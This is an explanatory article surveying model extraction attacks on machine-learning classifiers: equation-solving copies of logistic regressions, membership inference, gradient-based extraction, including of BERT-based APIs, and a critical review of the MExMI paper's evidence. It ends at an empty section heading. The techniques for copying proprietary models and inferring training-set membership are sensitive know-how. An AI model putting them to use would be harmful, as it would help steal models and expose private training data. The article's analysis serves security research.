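# How membership inference and gradient access make machine-learning models easier to copy

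## Model extraction, membership inference and gradients

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. A company may spend heavily to gather data and train a classifier, keep the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on its own servers, and charge customers for each output. A customer who collects enough outputs can train a second model on them, and that model may behave much like the first. The original is called the victim model, and the second is called the copy.

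The basic attacker has only the model's inputs and outputs. Some attackers also have signs of which examples were in the victim model's training set, the rates at which the model's output changes as its input changes, or part of its weights. How much this information reduces the work of copying the model, or makes the copy more exact, depends on what one means by "exact", "cheap" and "access", and papers in the field use all three words loosely.

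Model extraction took its present form in 2016, when Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML were renting out trained models through web interfaces. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, noticed that these services returned a high-precision probability for each class along with the predicted class, and that these probabilities made it possible to copy many of the models. A customer might copy a model to avoid paying per query, to search in private for messages that get past a spam filter, or to obtain confidential training data through the copy. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, sort such motives into theft, where the attacker wants a working model, and reconnaissance, where the attacker uses the copy to prepare another attack on the victim.

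### The extraction loop

An extraction has four steps. The attacker chooses inputs, sends them to the victim model and records the answers, trains a copy on these input-answer pairs, and tests the copy on inputs held back from training. Many attacks then repeat these steps, using the current copy to choose the next inputs.

Choosing inputs well can eliminate most of the queries an attacker needs to copy a model. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, point out that the attacker's problem closely resembles active learning, in which a learner picks examples carefully to limit how many labels it must request. Suppose the victim model takes a single number between 0 and 1 and answers "no" below some threshold and "yes" above it. An attacker who sends random numbers needs on the order of 100 answers to locate the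 threshold to within 0.01, while one who always sends the midpoint of the interval still in doubt needs seven.

The attacker can take the inputs from a candidate pool, a stock of unlabelled examples such as photographs from the web, or make them up. Chandrasekaran and colleagues think extraction is best modelled with made-up inputs, since an attacker doesn't have to send realistic ones. Jagielski and colleagues, who worked on image classifiers, instead assume a supply of natural images, because they found it hard to train a copy without one.

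For the third step the attacker usually trains the copy in the ordinary way, with the victim's answers in place of human labels. In the simplest case no training is necessary, only algebra. A logistic regression with $d$ inputs has $d$ weights $w$ and a constant $\beta$, and its score for the positive class is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta .$$

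The attacker knows $x$ and $p$, so each score gives one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ independent equations determine all the unknowns. For example, three queries are enough to recover a model with two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and constant 0.5. The input (0, 0) gets the score 0.622, whose log-odds (the left side of the second equation) are 0.5, so the constant is 0.5. The input (1, 0) gets 0.924, or log-odds of 2.5, so the first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. The input (0, 1) gets 0.378, or log-odds of −0.5, so the second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.

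Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic regression models they had trained on public data. They needed 41 queries on average to copy a model, and 113 at most. Each copy gave the same label as the original on every input tested, and the two models' probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. At Google's prices of the time, the attack would have cost under ten US cents, regardless of how much training data the owner had used.

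Equation solving, though, requires the attacker to know the model's architecture and make one to four queries per parameter, according to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing. The inputs can be nonsense. A neural network's equations have no closed-form solution, so the attacker numerically minimises the mismatch between the copy's outputs and the original's, and may settle on a model that only nearly fits. Tramèr and colleagues copied a small network with 2,225 parameters. Their copy agreed with the original on 98.17% of test inputs after 1,112 queries, and on 99.96% after 11,125. For deep networks, such systems of equations are increasingly difficult even to formulate, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025).

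The form of a model's output affects how hard the model is to copy as much as its size does. When Tramèr and colleagues used only hard labels (the predicted class alone), their copies still matched the target models on over 99% of the input space for several kinds of model, but the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

The attacker's goal determines whether the test in the fourth step counts as a success. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three goals. For an input $x$, $V(x)$ is the victim's label, $C(x)$ is the copy's label, and $y$ is the true label.

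- Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which $C(x)=y$.
- Fidelity is the share on which $C(x)=V(x)$, right or wrong.
- Functional equivalence means that the copy gives the same output as the victim on every possible input.

Suppose the victim model labels 90 of 100 test photographs correctly. One copy also gets 90 right, but its ten mistakes fall on other photographs. The two models disagree on twenty photographs, so the copy has 90% accuracy but only 80% fidelity. Another copy gives the same wrong labels as the victim on the same ten photographs, so it has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity. Either copy would suit a thief who just wants a photograph classifier, but someone who wants to practice fooling the victim needs the second. Tramèr and colleagues note in a footnote that a copy can even be more accurate than the victim and still have low fidelity.

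The accuracy of the two models limits how high or low fidelity can be. If the victim's accuracy is $a$ and the copy's is $b$, fidelity must lie between $a+b-1$ and $1-|a-b|$. This range is narrow when both models are very accurate. In an experiment by Jagielski and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the victim was 95.75% accurate. A copy built from 4,000 answers was 93.29% accurate and agreed with the victim on 93.99% of test images. If both models were only 60% accurate, fidelity could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, so accuracy alone would give almost no information about it.

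Randomness in training also makes a copy differ from the victim model. The initial weights and the order of the examples are random, and rounding in graphics processors varies from run to run. Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, by training models repeatedly on the same labelled data. The models agreed on 93.4% of test images. When the initial weights and the order of examples were both fixed, agreement rose only to 93.7% on test images and was 65.7% on uniformly random inputs. They conclude that even an attacker with the victim's exact training set could not exceed about 93.4% fidelity. That limit does not hold in general, because one of their own copies, of a classifier for house-number digits, reached 97.61%. The 93.4% figure comes from a task on which the models were only about 90% accurate. The experiment does show that retraining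 on the same data will not reproduce a model's mistakes.

To make a functionally equivalent copy, an attacker therefore has to work out the weights instead of training new ones, and even then cannot expect to recover their exact values. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling every weight leading into such a unit and halving every weight leading out leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so the attacker cannot distinguish the two versions by querying them.

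Some networks are also impractical to copy exactly. Jagielski and colleagues construct a family of two-layer networks that return zero almost everywhere, so the attacker has to find the small region where they do not. With $p$ possible values per input and a network of width $3k$, that takes on the order of $p^k$ queries, or about a trillion for 256 brightness levels and $k=5$. Guaranteeing functional equivalence efficiently therefore requires an assumption about the victim network that rules out such cases.

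### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding whether a given example was in a model's training set. It began as a privacy problem. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set would reveal their diagnosis. Evidence that a model was trained on a given example, or on something like it, might also help someone copying the model choose which inputs to send it.

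Membership inference is possible because training fits a model to members, the examples in its training set, and not to non-members. A classifier's usual training loss on an example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, so the loss is 0.51 at $p=0.6$ and 0.01 at $p=0.99$. Training can keep lowering a large model's loss on members after its performance on new examples has stopped improving. This overfitting makes the model unusually confident on members. The simplest attack labels an example a member if the model's confidence on it exceeds some threshold.

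*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes a more elaborate method that uses shadow models, which imitate the target but have training sets that the attacker knows. A classifier learns from the shadow models' outputs to tell members of a training set from non-members. The researchers tested the method on equal numbers of each, so guessing would give a precision of 0.5. The attack's precision was 0.505 against a model that Google's service had trained to sort shoppers into two classes, which was 99.9% accurate on its training data and 98.4% accurate on new data. The precision rose to 0.935 against a model for 100 classes, which scored 99.9% and 65.9%.

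Shokri and colleagues concluded that a model's structure, as well as the gap between its training and test accuracy, affects how much it leaks. A model from Amazon's service had a wider gap (100% against 50.4%) than Google's but leaked less. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) made the link between overfitting and leakage precise in many settings, and also gave a training algorithm designed to create the leak. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) found that in models that generalise well, the members still exposed are often outliers, such as noisy or hard-to-classify examples.

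High confidence does not reliably show that an input was in the training set. A model may classify a photograph with high confidence because it was trained on that photograph, or because the photograph shows an ordinary cat. An attacker who ranks inputs by confidence to infer membership may therefore be ranking them by how easy they are to classify.

The term "membership query" adds to the confusion. In learning theory, it means a request for a model's output at a chosen input. A yes-or-no classifier defines a set of inputs, those it labels "yes", so asking for the label of $x$ is asking whether $x$ belongs to that set. The term does not refer to membership in a training set. Tramèr and colleagues and Chandrasekaran and colleagues both use it in this older sense, but "function query" is clearer.

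### Input gradients and parameter gradients

A gradient is a list of rates of change, and two quite different lists go by that name. The input gradient of a model $f$ at an input $x$ is

$$\nabla_x f(x)=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1},\dots,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right),$$

one number for each input value, measuring how fast the output changes as that value changes. A service might release it for respectable reasons. Arranged as a picture, the input gradient of an image classifier is the most basic saliency map, a display of the pixels that mattered to the decision, and people subject to automated decisions increasingly ask for explanations of this sort.

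*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out that for a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$ the input gradient is $w$ at every $x$, so a single gradient query reveals all the weights. It also proves a similar but harder result for small neural networks. The logistic regression from before can be copied almost as quickly. The gradient of its score is $p(1-p)\,w$, which is (0.470, −0.235) at the input (0, 0). Dividing by $p(1-p)=0.235$ gives the weights 2 and −1, and the score gives the constant. One query that returns both a score and a gradient therefore replaces three score-only queries, and would replace 1,001 if the model had a thousand inputs.

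The parameter gradient lists the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. A training algorithm computes it repeatedly, each time moving the weights a small step in the opposite direction. For the linear model with squared error $(w\cdot x-y)^2$, the parameter gradient is $2(w\cdot x-y)\,x$, a multiple of the training example, so in this simplest case it exposes the data, whereas the input gradient exposes the weights. Extraction with gradients usually involves both kinds. The attacker requests input gradients from the victim model, then trains the copy using the copy's own parameter gradients, which the attacker computes locally.

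An attacker with precise scores can approximate an input gradient even if the service doesn't return gradients. The attacker queries $x$, then changes each of the $d$ input values slightly in turn and records how the score changes, which takes $d+1$ function queries. A gradient interface therefore reduces the number of queries by a factor of roughly $d$, which is the saving that Milli and colleagues derive for small networks. (They call function queries "membership queries".) For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ is 150,528, so the saving can be very large. If the service returns only hard labels, a gradient interface does more than save queries, because a tiny change to the input almost never changes the label and the attacker can't approximate the gradient this way.

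### What the attacker knows and what the interface returns

Papers usually classify attacks as black-box (the attacker sees only outputs), white-box (the attacker sees all the internals) or grey-box (the attacker sees outputs and some of the internals). These terms don't distinguish what the attacker already knows about the model from what the interface returns. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) separate the two in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations. In their scheme, a complete description of an attack also states the goal, the attacker's own data and the query budget.

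Even ordinary replies come in degrees. Jagielski and colleagues list five: the top label alone, the top label with its score, the scores of the few likeliest classes, the scores of all classes, and the logits, which are the raw values behind the scores. Explanations come on top of these, and Oksuz and colleagues identify five paths by which one can reach an attacker:

- The service returns it in reply to the attacker's own query ("target-released").
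- The attacker works it out from ordinary predictions or from a substitute model ("attacker-derived").
- Another user received it legitimately, and it then leaked or was passed on ("secondary disclosure").
- The attacker has the access of a developer or auditor ("privileged access").
- The owner published an explanation of the whole model, such as a simplified stand-in for it ("released global artifact").

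Nearly all the extraction studies in the review rely on the first path. The second deserves attention because the obvious remedy, switching off explanations, does not block it. Attackers can still make small changes to inputs and observe the scores.

Milli and colleagues studied a service that keeps its weights secret but returns input gradients. Calling this setting "black-box" is accurate about the weights but badly misleading about the danger, since a single gradient query reveals the weights of a linear model. "White-box" would wrongly suggest that the attacker can read the parameters. The two-part description fits this case because it records both that the attacker knows little about the model beforehand and that the interface returns a great deal of information.

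Many companies take a published language model such as Google's BERT, fine-tune it (train it further) on their own task, and keep the resulting classifier private. The interface returns only ordinary outputs, but an attacker can start from the same published weights. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) assumes an attacker of this kind. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues made the same assumption in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) and found that even random sequences of words could serve as queries.

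This case blurs the distinction somewhat. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the attacker knows the victim's starting weights but not its final ones. One could count that as knowledge of the model, or say only that the attacker has a good language model. Jagielski and colleagues in effect do both, since their taxonomy lists public pretrained models once as knowledge of the task and once as knowledge of the victim. One can test whether the difference matters by giving the attacker a different public base model of equal quality. If the attack works just as well, knowing the victim's own starting point added nothing.

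The hardest case is a training protocol that returns gradients but no predictions. In split federated learning, several clients train a model jointly with a server; each client runs the first layers and the server runs the rest. A client sends the server its intermediate values and a label, and receives the gradient of the loss with respect to those values. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) considers a malicious client who knows the first layers completely, knows the architecture of the server's part but not its weights, and gets no predictions. This falls outside the usual definition of grey-box access, which includes outputs. The gradients still reveal some information about the withheld predictions, because the gradient of the loss depends on the probabilities the server computed.

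The attacker's knowledge and interface are again easy to state separately, but the five paths fit this protocol poorly. Oksuz and colleagues leave such protocols out of their core comparison because they consider the gradient a by-product of training and not an explanation, and they place it in the wider family of privileged access. However, a client needs no privilege beyond having joined. It sends a query and gets a gradient back, much as on the first path. For extraction, the gradient's purpose seems to matter less than the attacker's ability to request it.

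### What counts as cost

Most papers measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it needs. Zhao and colleagues list four constraints on the attacker: the number of queries, computing power, time, and data to stand in for the victim's training set.

The cost of extracting a model is the number of queries multiplied by the seller's price per query, and for small models it is trivial. Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimated that most linear classifiers hosted by Amazon could be extracted from hard labels alone for 9 US cents. If the service randomised its answers as a defence, the estimate rose to 3.65 dollars. At their listed price of a hundredth of a cent per query, these amounts would buy about 900 and 36,500 queries.

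Data can replace queries, so a low query count can be misleading. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker had all 50,000 of the victim's training images, but not their labels. Ordinary training on 4,000 of the victim's answers produced a copy with 86.51% accuracy. A method that also learned from the unlabelled images reached 87.98% with 250 answers, a sixteenth as many, but it depended on a collection of images that few real attackers would have.

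Computation can also take longer than querying. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a face recogniser with 412,160 unknown parameters from 41,216 queries. They estimated that sending the queries one after another would take less than an hour, but solving the equations took ten hours.

Oksuz and colleagues stress that queries vary in how much information they return and how much computation they need. On CIFAR-10, a function query returns at most ten scores, while the input gradient of a single output contains 3,072 numbers. Some other explanation methods run the victim model many times to answer one request, which counts as one query for the attacker even though the owner pays for every run.

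## Choosing queries by membership inference

How much an attacker learns from a query depends on the input as well as on what the interface returns. An attacker who has 150,000 unlabelled photographs but can send only 16,000 queries has to choose which photographs to send, and some may also be in the victim's training set. Xiao, Ye and colleagues argue in *MExMI* (2022) that the attacker should use membership inference to find the photographs in the training set and favour them. Nearly all the direct evidence for this idea comes from their own experiments.

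### Drawing queries from a pool

MExMI extends pool-based extraction, in which every query is a real example from a candidate pool. In Knockoff Nets, which Orekondy and colleagues published in 2019, the attacker draws images from a large public collection, either at random or by a policy learned along the way. In ActiveThief, which Pal and colleagues published in 2020, the attacker borrows the selection rules of active learning: in each round, the attacker uses the current copy to score the rest of the pool and sends the examples with the best scores. Xiao and colleagues took ActiveThief as their baseline and ran it with three scoring rules:

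- Entropy uncertainty picks the examples on which the copy is least sure. The entropy of a set of class probabilities is $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. With two classes it is 0.69 when the copy gives each a probability of 0.5, and 0.06 when it gives 0.99 and 0.01.
- Greedy k-center picks the example whose output from the copy lies farthest from the outputs of everything already queried, which spreads the queries out.
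- Adversarial deep-fool picks the examples that need the smallest change before the copy assigns them to another class. These lie closest to the copy's boundaries between classes.

Active learning normally assumes that the pool comes from the same source as the training data. An extraction attacker can seldom meet this condition, because the victim's owner keeps the training data private and the attacker has to use whatever data is public. Xiao and colleagues think earlier attacks failed to account for this difference, which could make a rule like entropy uncertainty choose poor queries. Suppose the victim sorts photographs into ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and the pool includes a teapot. The copy's prediction for the teapot will be very uncertain, so the rule will rank it near the top, although the victim's output for it would provide little information about cats and lorries.

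### The MExMI loop

In the main experiment, the victim was an image classifier trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with 96.10% accuracy. The pool held those images and 100,000 more from a shrunken version of ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. The attacker could make 16,000 queries, in eight rounds of 2,000, and the victim returned a probability for every class.

1. The attacker sends 2,000 random photographs from the pool and records the answers.
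2. From these records the attacker trains shadow models, and from the shadow models a classifier that separates members from non-members.
3. The membership classifier looks at the victim's answers and sorts the queried photographs into likely members and likely non-members. The attacker trains the copy on all of them, but an error on a likely member counts five times as much.
4. The attacker runs the copy on every photograph still in the pool, applies the membership classifier to the copy's outputs, and sets aside the likely non-members.
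5. The active-learning rule picks the next 2,000 queries from the photographs that remain. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out.
6. The attacker applies the membership classifier to the copy's outputs on the whole pool, which gives a list of presumed training images. The victim has never labelled most of these. A semi-supervised method, which learns from labelled and unlabelled examples together, then trains the copy on this list and the 16,000 answers.

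Changing the five-to-one ratio in step 3 had little effect. With both filters on, fidelity was 89.61% at three to one, 90.14% at five to one and 90.21% at seven to one.

Step 4 tests membership on the copy to save queries. Testing the whole pool on the victim would take 150,000 queries, more than nine times the budget, whereas testing it on the copy uses none, because the copy runs on the attacker's own computer. This assumes that the copy, like the victim, behaves differently on the victim's training images. That is far from obvious, because the copy has not yet been trained on the photographs left in the pool and so cannot have overfitted to any of them. Any trace of membership it shows must have come through the victim's answers to other photographs.

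The shadow models in step 2 also needed some work. A shadow model normally has a labelled training set of about the same size and kind as the victim's, and this attacker has a few thousand answers on a mixture of images. Xiao and colleagues therefore devised a score for judging a shadow model without access to the victim's data:

$$Q = -\log_{10}(\ell_s)\times n_s^{0.05},$$

where $\ell_s$ is the shadow model's training loss and $n_s$ the size of its training set. The exponent makes size nearly irrelevant: the second factor is 1.46 for 2,000 examples and 1.53 for 5,000. What counts is a very low loss. A score of 6 with 2,000 examples requires a loss of about 0.00008, which means that the shadow model has fitted its examples almost perfectly, as a good victim model fits its own. Above that score, membership classifiers were nearly as accurate as one built from a shadow model with the victim's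 real training set.

### What the attack gained

The table gives fidelity in per cent, averaged over five runs. AG's News is a set of news articles on four topics. Its pool held 50,000 training articles and 100,000 texts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. The attacker could make 30,000 queries over six rounds.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, entropy | CIFAR-10, k-center | CIFAR-10, deep-fool | AG's News, entropy | AG's News, k-center |
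|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveThief | 84.65 | 86.26 | 82.93 | 81.36 | 85.03 |
| Pool filter only (step 4) | 85.38 | 85.84 | 86.17 | 84.76 | 86.61 |
| Loss weights only (step 3) | 85.48 | 87.68 | 84.57 | 82.06 | 85.84 |
| Both | 89.10 | 90.16 | 90.14 | 85.18 | 87.26 |
| Both, then semi-supervised training | 92.41 | 94.06 | 94.07 | 85.82 | 88.49 |
| ActiveThief, pool of training examples only | 93.31 | 93.71 | 93.66 | 90.68 | 91.03 |

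MExMI's headline result is a gain of 11.14 points on CIFAR-10, from 82.93% to 94.07%. Membership filtering and weighting account for 7.21 points, and semi-supervised training for the other 3.93. The gain is this large partly because it is measured against deep-fool, which was the weakest of the three rules without MExMI and marginally the best with it. An attacker switching from k-center, the strongest baseline, to the best version of MExMI would have gained 7.81 points.

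Xiao and colleagues conclude that the pool filter and the loss weights reinforce each other. Under deep-fool, the filter alone added 3.24 points and the weights alone added 1.64, but together they added 7.21. The filter was unreliable on its own, and under k-center it slightly lowered fidelity. On AG's News the gains were smaller, at 4.46 and 3.46 points, and semi-supervised training contributed only about one point.

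Restricting the victim's answers did not stop the attack. When the victim returned only the top score, fidelity under deep-fool rose from 79.53% to 91.00%, a slightly larger gain than when it returned all the probabilities. Ordinary training improvements unrelated to membership also helped. Without the semi-supervised step, richer data augmentation (training on altered versions of each image) and averaging several copies raised the deep-fool result from 90.14% to 92.84%.

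Xiao and colleagues also tried the attack on a commercial platform, Huawei's ModelArts. They trained their own victim model there on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, without knowing which architecture the platform used. ModelArts returned the five highest probabilities, rounded to three decimals. With 7,000 queries, the full attack reached 90.32% fidelity, and the version without semi-supervised training reached 89.45%. All versions beat ActiveThief, but the comparison is shown only in a graph, where the curves end close together.

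The size of the pool in that test is unclear. The appendix lists 2,500 house-number images and 5,000 ImageNet images, in which case ActiveThief would have queried almost the whole pool, leaving little for a filter to choose. According to the main text, querying the entire pool would cost ten times the attack's budget, which would fit a pool of about 75,000 images. The test shows that the attack runs against a hosted model of unknown architecture, but it's weaker evidence that choosing queries by membership helped.

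### More accurate, or more faithful?

MExMI reports its main results as fidelity, but the copy's accuracy rose about as much. In the best case, accuracy rose from 82.27% with ActiveThief to 93.47% with MExMI, a gain of 11.20 points, while fidelity gained 11.14. Fidelity minus accuracy equals the share of test images on which the copy makes the same mistake as the victim, minus the share that the copy classifies correctly and the victim does not. That difference was 0.66 points for ActiveThief and 0.60 for MExMI. So the copy became a much better classifier of CIFAR-10 images, and its agreement with the victim rose because the victim is a good classifier too.

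The results are more mixed for an attacker who wants to use the copy to fool the victim. Xiao and colleagues used each copy to make adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them, and measured the share that the victim also misclassified. That share rose from 51.76% to 63.87% under entropy uncertainty, but only from 57.59% to 58.57% under deep-fool, where fidelity had risen most.

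### The argument, premise by premise

The case for MExMI can be laid out like this:

Premise 1: The victim's own training examples make better queries than other examples.

Premise 2: The attacker's pool contains some of those training examples.

Premise 3: The membership filter can pick them out.

Conclusion: An attacker who selects by membership gets a better copy from the same number of queries.

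The experiments support the conclusion for the pools that Xiao and colleagues used. But a filter might improve a copy for some other reason, so a rise in fidelity alone is not evidence for the premises. The reason matters for predicting whether the attack would work elsewhere and for working out how to stop it.

### Are training examples better queries?

Before introducing their attack, Xiao and colleagues tested whether fidelity rises when the query pool overlaps the victim's training set. They trained a victim model on the first 25,000 CIFAR-10 training images and ran ActiveThief on it three times, each time with a different pool of 25,000 images. Fidelity was 90.32% when the pool was the other 25,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 91.29% when half the pool was images from the victim's training set, and 92.30% when the pool was the victim's whole training set.

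This is the right comparison because all the images come from the same collection and differ only in whether the victim trained on them. Membership raised the figure by two points. Chance variation in the test images would shift each figure by about 0.3 points, so the rise is probably real. However, it was measured on only one victim, and the paper doesn't report how much these three figures vary between runs.

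Two points is also much less than the gain from having suitable images in the pool. When Xiao and colleagues ran plain ActiveThief on a pool of 150,000 images that included none of the victim's training images, fidelity was 76.30%. With 50,000 training images in the pool, it was 82.93%, even though the attacker made no attempt to find them.

Other researchers have found that membership itself matters little or not at all. In *ML-Doctor*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) ran extraction attacks on five architectures and four image datasets. Some attackers had part of the victim's training set, and others had different images from the same distribution. Having part of the training set did not significantly improve the copies.

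In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) varied how much of the training set the attacker held. The copy was 79.21% accurate when the attacker used a tenth of CIFAR-10's training images as queries, and 92.09% accurate with half of them. The victim was 95.54% accurate. They conclude that access to data from the victim's distribution matters more than how the attacker chooses queries. They reached the same conclusion on three other image tasks with Knockoff Nets, using both random selection and a simplified version they made of its learned policy. Extra ImageNet queries helped a lot when the attacker had few images from the victim's distribution, but very little when the attacker had many.

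Shafran and colleagues' attackers used the victim's actual training images. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that other images from the same distribution might work equally well. The copy learned almost as much from the true labels as from the victim's answers, so the victim's answers added little beyond correct labels. This suggests that a training image is a good query mainly because it's a good example of the task. But the researchers measured only accuracy, so they would not have detected an advantage in reproducing the victim's mistakes.

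When ActiveThief's pool contained only training images, it had, in effect, a perfect membership filter. It reached 93.71% with k-center and 93.66% with deep-fool, and the full MExMI attack beat both. Better detection of members cannot explain why MExMI outperformed a perfect filter. The semi-supervised step may explain it, because it lets the copy learn from tens of thousands of images that the attacker never used as queries.

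Semi-supervised learning does not need membership inference. Jagielski and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 copy from 250 answers without it, and an attacker could use any set of images that resemble the task. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless present the semi-supervised step as unique to their attack, arguing that other pool-based attackers cannot tell training examples from the rest of the pool. Their comparison omits ActiveThief followed by semi-supervised training, which would have been a fairer baseline for the full attack.

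### Does the pool contain members?

An attacker can use membership inference to select training examples only if their own data contains some. If the owner collected photographs from the public web, an attacker who does the same may well pick up some of them, but overlap is unlikely if the owner trained the model on a hospital's private scans.

Xiao and colleagues say their attack does not require members in the pool. They tested this by varying the share of training images in a pool fixed at 150,000, using the deep-fool rule throughout.

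| Share of training images in the pool | ActiveThief | Pool filter only | Both filter and weights | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.30 | 74.23 | 77.40 | 79.11 |
| A quarter | 81.07 | 83.91 | 89.99 | 92.91 |
| A third | 82.93 | 86.17 | 90.14 | 94.07 |

With no training images, the full attack still did better, but by 2.81 points instead of 11.14, and more than half of that smaller gain came from semi-supervised training. The pool filter hurt performance when used alone. Xiao and colleagues explain that it found no members, discarded most of the pool, and left active learning with too little to choose from.

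The experiment can't establish that the attack depends on members, because all the CIFAR-10 images in the pool were training images. Removing the members therefore also removed every image known to come from the victim's collection. A pool with 50,000 CIFAR-10 images that weren't used to train the victim might have given results close to either the bottom or the top row of the table.

The field's usual terms make this hard to notice. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers and sorts the attackers' data into four kinds: original data, data from the same problem domain, data from outside it, and no real data. Some papers use "original" only for the victim's actual training set, and others use it for any data from the same distribution. The review uses the wider meaning, so a pool of members and a pool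 of similar non-members fall into the same class.

They also classed datasets with some accidental overlap as outside data when more than half of the examples came from elsewhere. That rule would put MExMI's default pool, which is two-thirds ImageNet, in the same class as a pool with no training images, even though the baseline's fidelity on the two differs by more than six points. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that attacks are comparable only when the attackers have the same knowledge of the data, the outputs and the architecture. By their count, the largest group of comparable attacks contains at most 11 papers.

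### Does the filter detect membership?

This is the weakest part of the argument, because every member in the default pool is a CIFAR-10 image and every non-member is an ImageNet image. A filter that didn't test for membership and simply kept images resembling the victim model's ten classes would appear just as good at finding training examples.

Xiao and colleagues report that their membership inference reached up to 84.13% precision on CIFAR-10, meaning that 84.13% of the images it flagged were members. ML-Leaks, an earlier attack that queried the victim directly without limit, reached 75.25%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that an attacker with an imperfect copy detected the victim's members more precisely than one with access to the victim itself. This would be surprising if both attacks relied on traces of overfitting, but less so if the copy had mostly learned to recognise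 CIFAR-10 images.

None of the experiments in the paper's appendix separates the two explanations. In one, the pool filter recovered more and more of the training images over successive rounds, but the only images it could wrongly flag were from ImageNet. The evaluation of the shadow models used 10,000 training images and 10,000 "non-training images", but the paper doesn't state where the second group came from. This evaluation also measured only detection, not the fidelity of any copy.

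Xiao and colleagues could have tested whether the filter recognised members or only CIFAR-10 images by using a pool they already had. The half-overlapping pool in their preliminary test held 12,500 images from the victim's training set and 12,500 others from the same collection, but they ran ActiveThief on it and not MExMI. Because every image in that pool came from CIFAR-10, the filter would have raised fidelity only if it recognised members. The gain would still have been small. ActiveThief scored 91.29% on the half-overlapping pool and 92.30% on a pool of members only, so perfect filtering would have added roughly one point. In the main experiment, the filter and weights added seven. The two set-ups differ in other ways, including the size of the victim's training set, but it seems likely that most of the seven points came from avoiding unsuitable images.

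The way the filter works supports the same conclusion. In step 4, it uses the copy's outputs on photographs the copy has not trained on. High confidence on one of these probably means that it resembles the photographs the copy has already learned from. The active-learning rule then picks the most uncertain or unusual photographs among those that pass. The filter would thus correct the weakness of uncertainty-based selection described earlier, because it would remove the teapot before the ranking. This would also explain why the filter alone gave no benefit on a pool of only outside images, which contained nothing suitable to keep.

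Step 3 is a purer use of membership inference because it uses the victim's own answers. But its effect is smaller, between 0.70 and 1.64 points when used alone, and even these figures come from pools in which the non-members were a different kind of data.

A third possible explanation, between the other two, is that an attacker who ranks a pool by membership score may be collecting informative examples, whether or not the victim trained on them. *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks* (2024) ranks examples by how much adding each one to the training data improves a model's performance. An attacker's copy of a CIFAR-10 model was 53.77% accurate when built with 1,000 high-importance queries, and 33.29% accurate with 1,000 low-importance ones. A membership test that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members also caught ten times as many high-importance training examples as low-importance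 ones.

Liu and colleagues found that the better membership inference worked on a model, the worse extraction tended to work ($r=-0.821$). Overfitting exposes members, but the overfitted models were mostly trained on complex data, which is hard for an attacker to match. Copies of a ResNet-18 trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, reached 92.7% fidelity, while copies of one trained on STL10, a more varied set of photographs, reached only 52.4%. Membership inference worked far better on the STL10 model. The signal that MExMI's filter relies on is thus strongest in models that are hard to copy. This could make it more useful there, though nobody seems to have tried. In large language models the signal is noisy. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that 713 of the 1,000 examples scored highest by a strong attack were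 members.

### Reconstructing training data instead of finding it

An attacker whose pool contains no members could try to generate inputs that resemble them. InverseNet (Gong et al., 2021) combines extraction with model inversion, which uses a model to reconstruct inputs similar to its training data. In a simple form of inversion, the attacker starts with random noise and adjusts it until a model confidently assigns it to a chosen class. InverseNet adds inputs made by inversion to queries selected from a public pool.

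Filtering a pool of images by membership inference yields real photographs, but only ones the attacker already has. Model inversion doesn't depend on the pool, but its simple form produces a typical example of a class. That example may not resemble any particular training image, and a set of such examples may lack the variety that makes queries useful.

Xiao and colleagues left InverseNet out of their experiments, saying that it performs about as well as ActiveThief with 16,000 queries and that an attacker could combine it with MExMI. If the two methods do perform similarly, reconstructed inputs brought little benefit at this budget. Real members might still help, because the reconstructions may have been poor. A comparison on a pool without members would have been more informative, because reconstruction should have the advantage there.

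### What differential privacy would do

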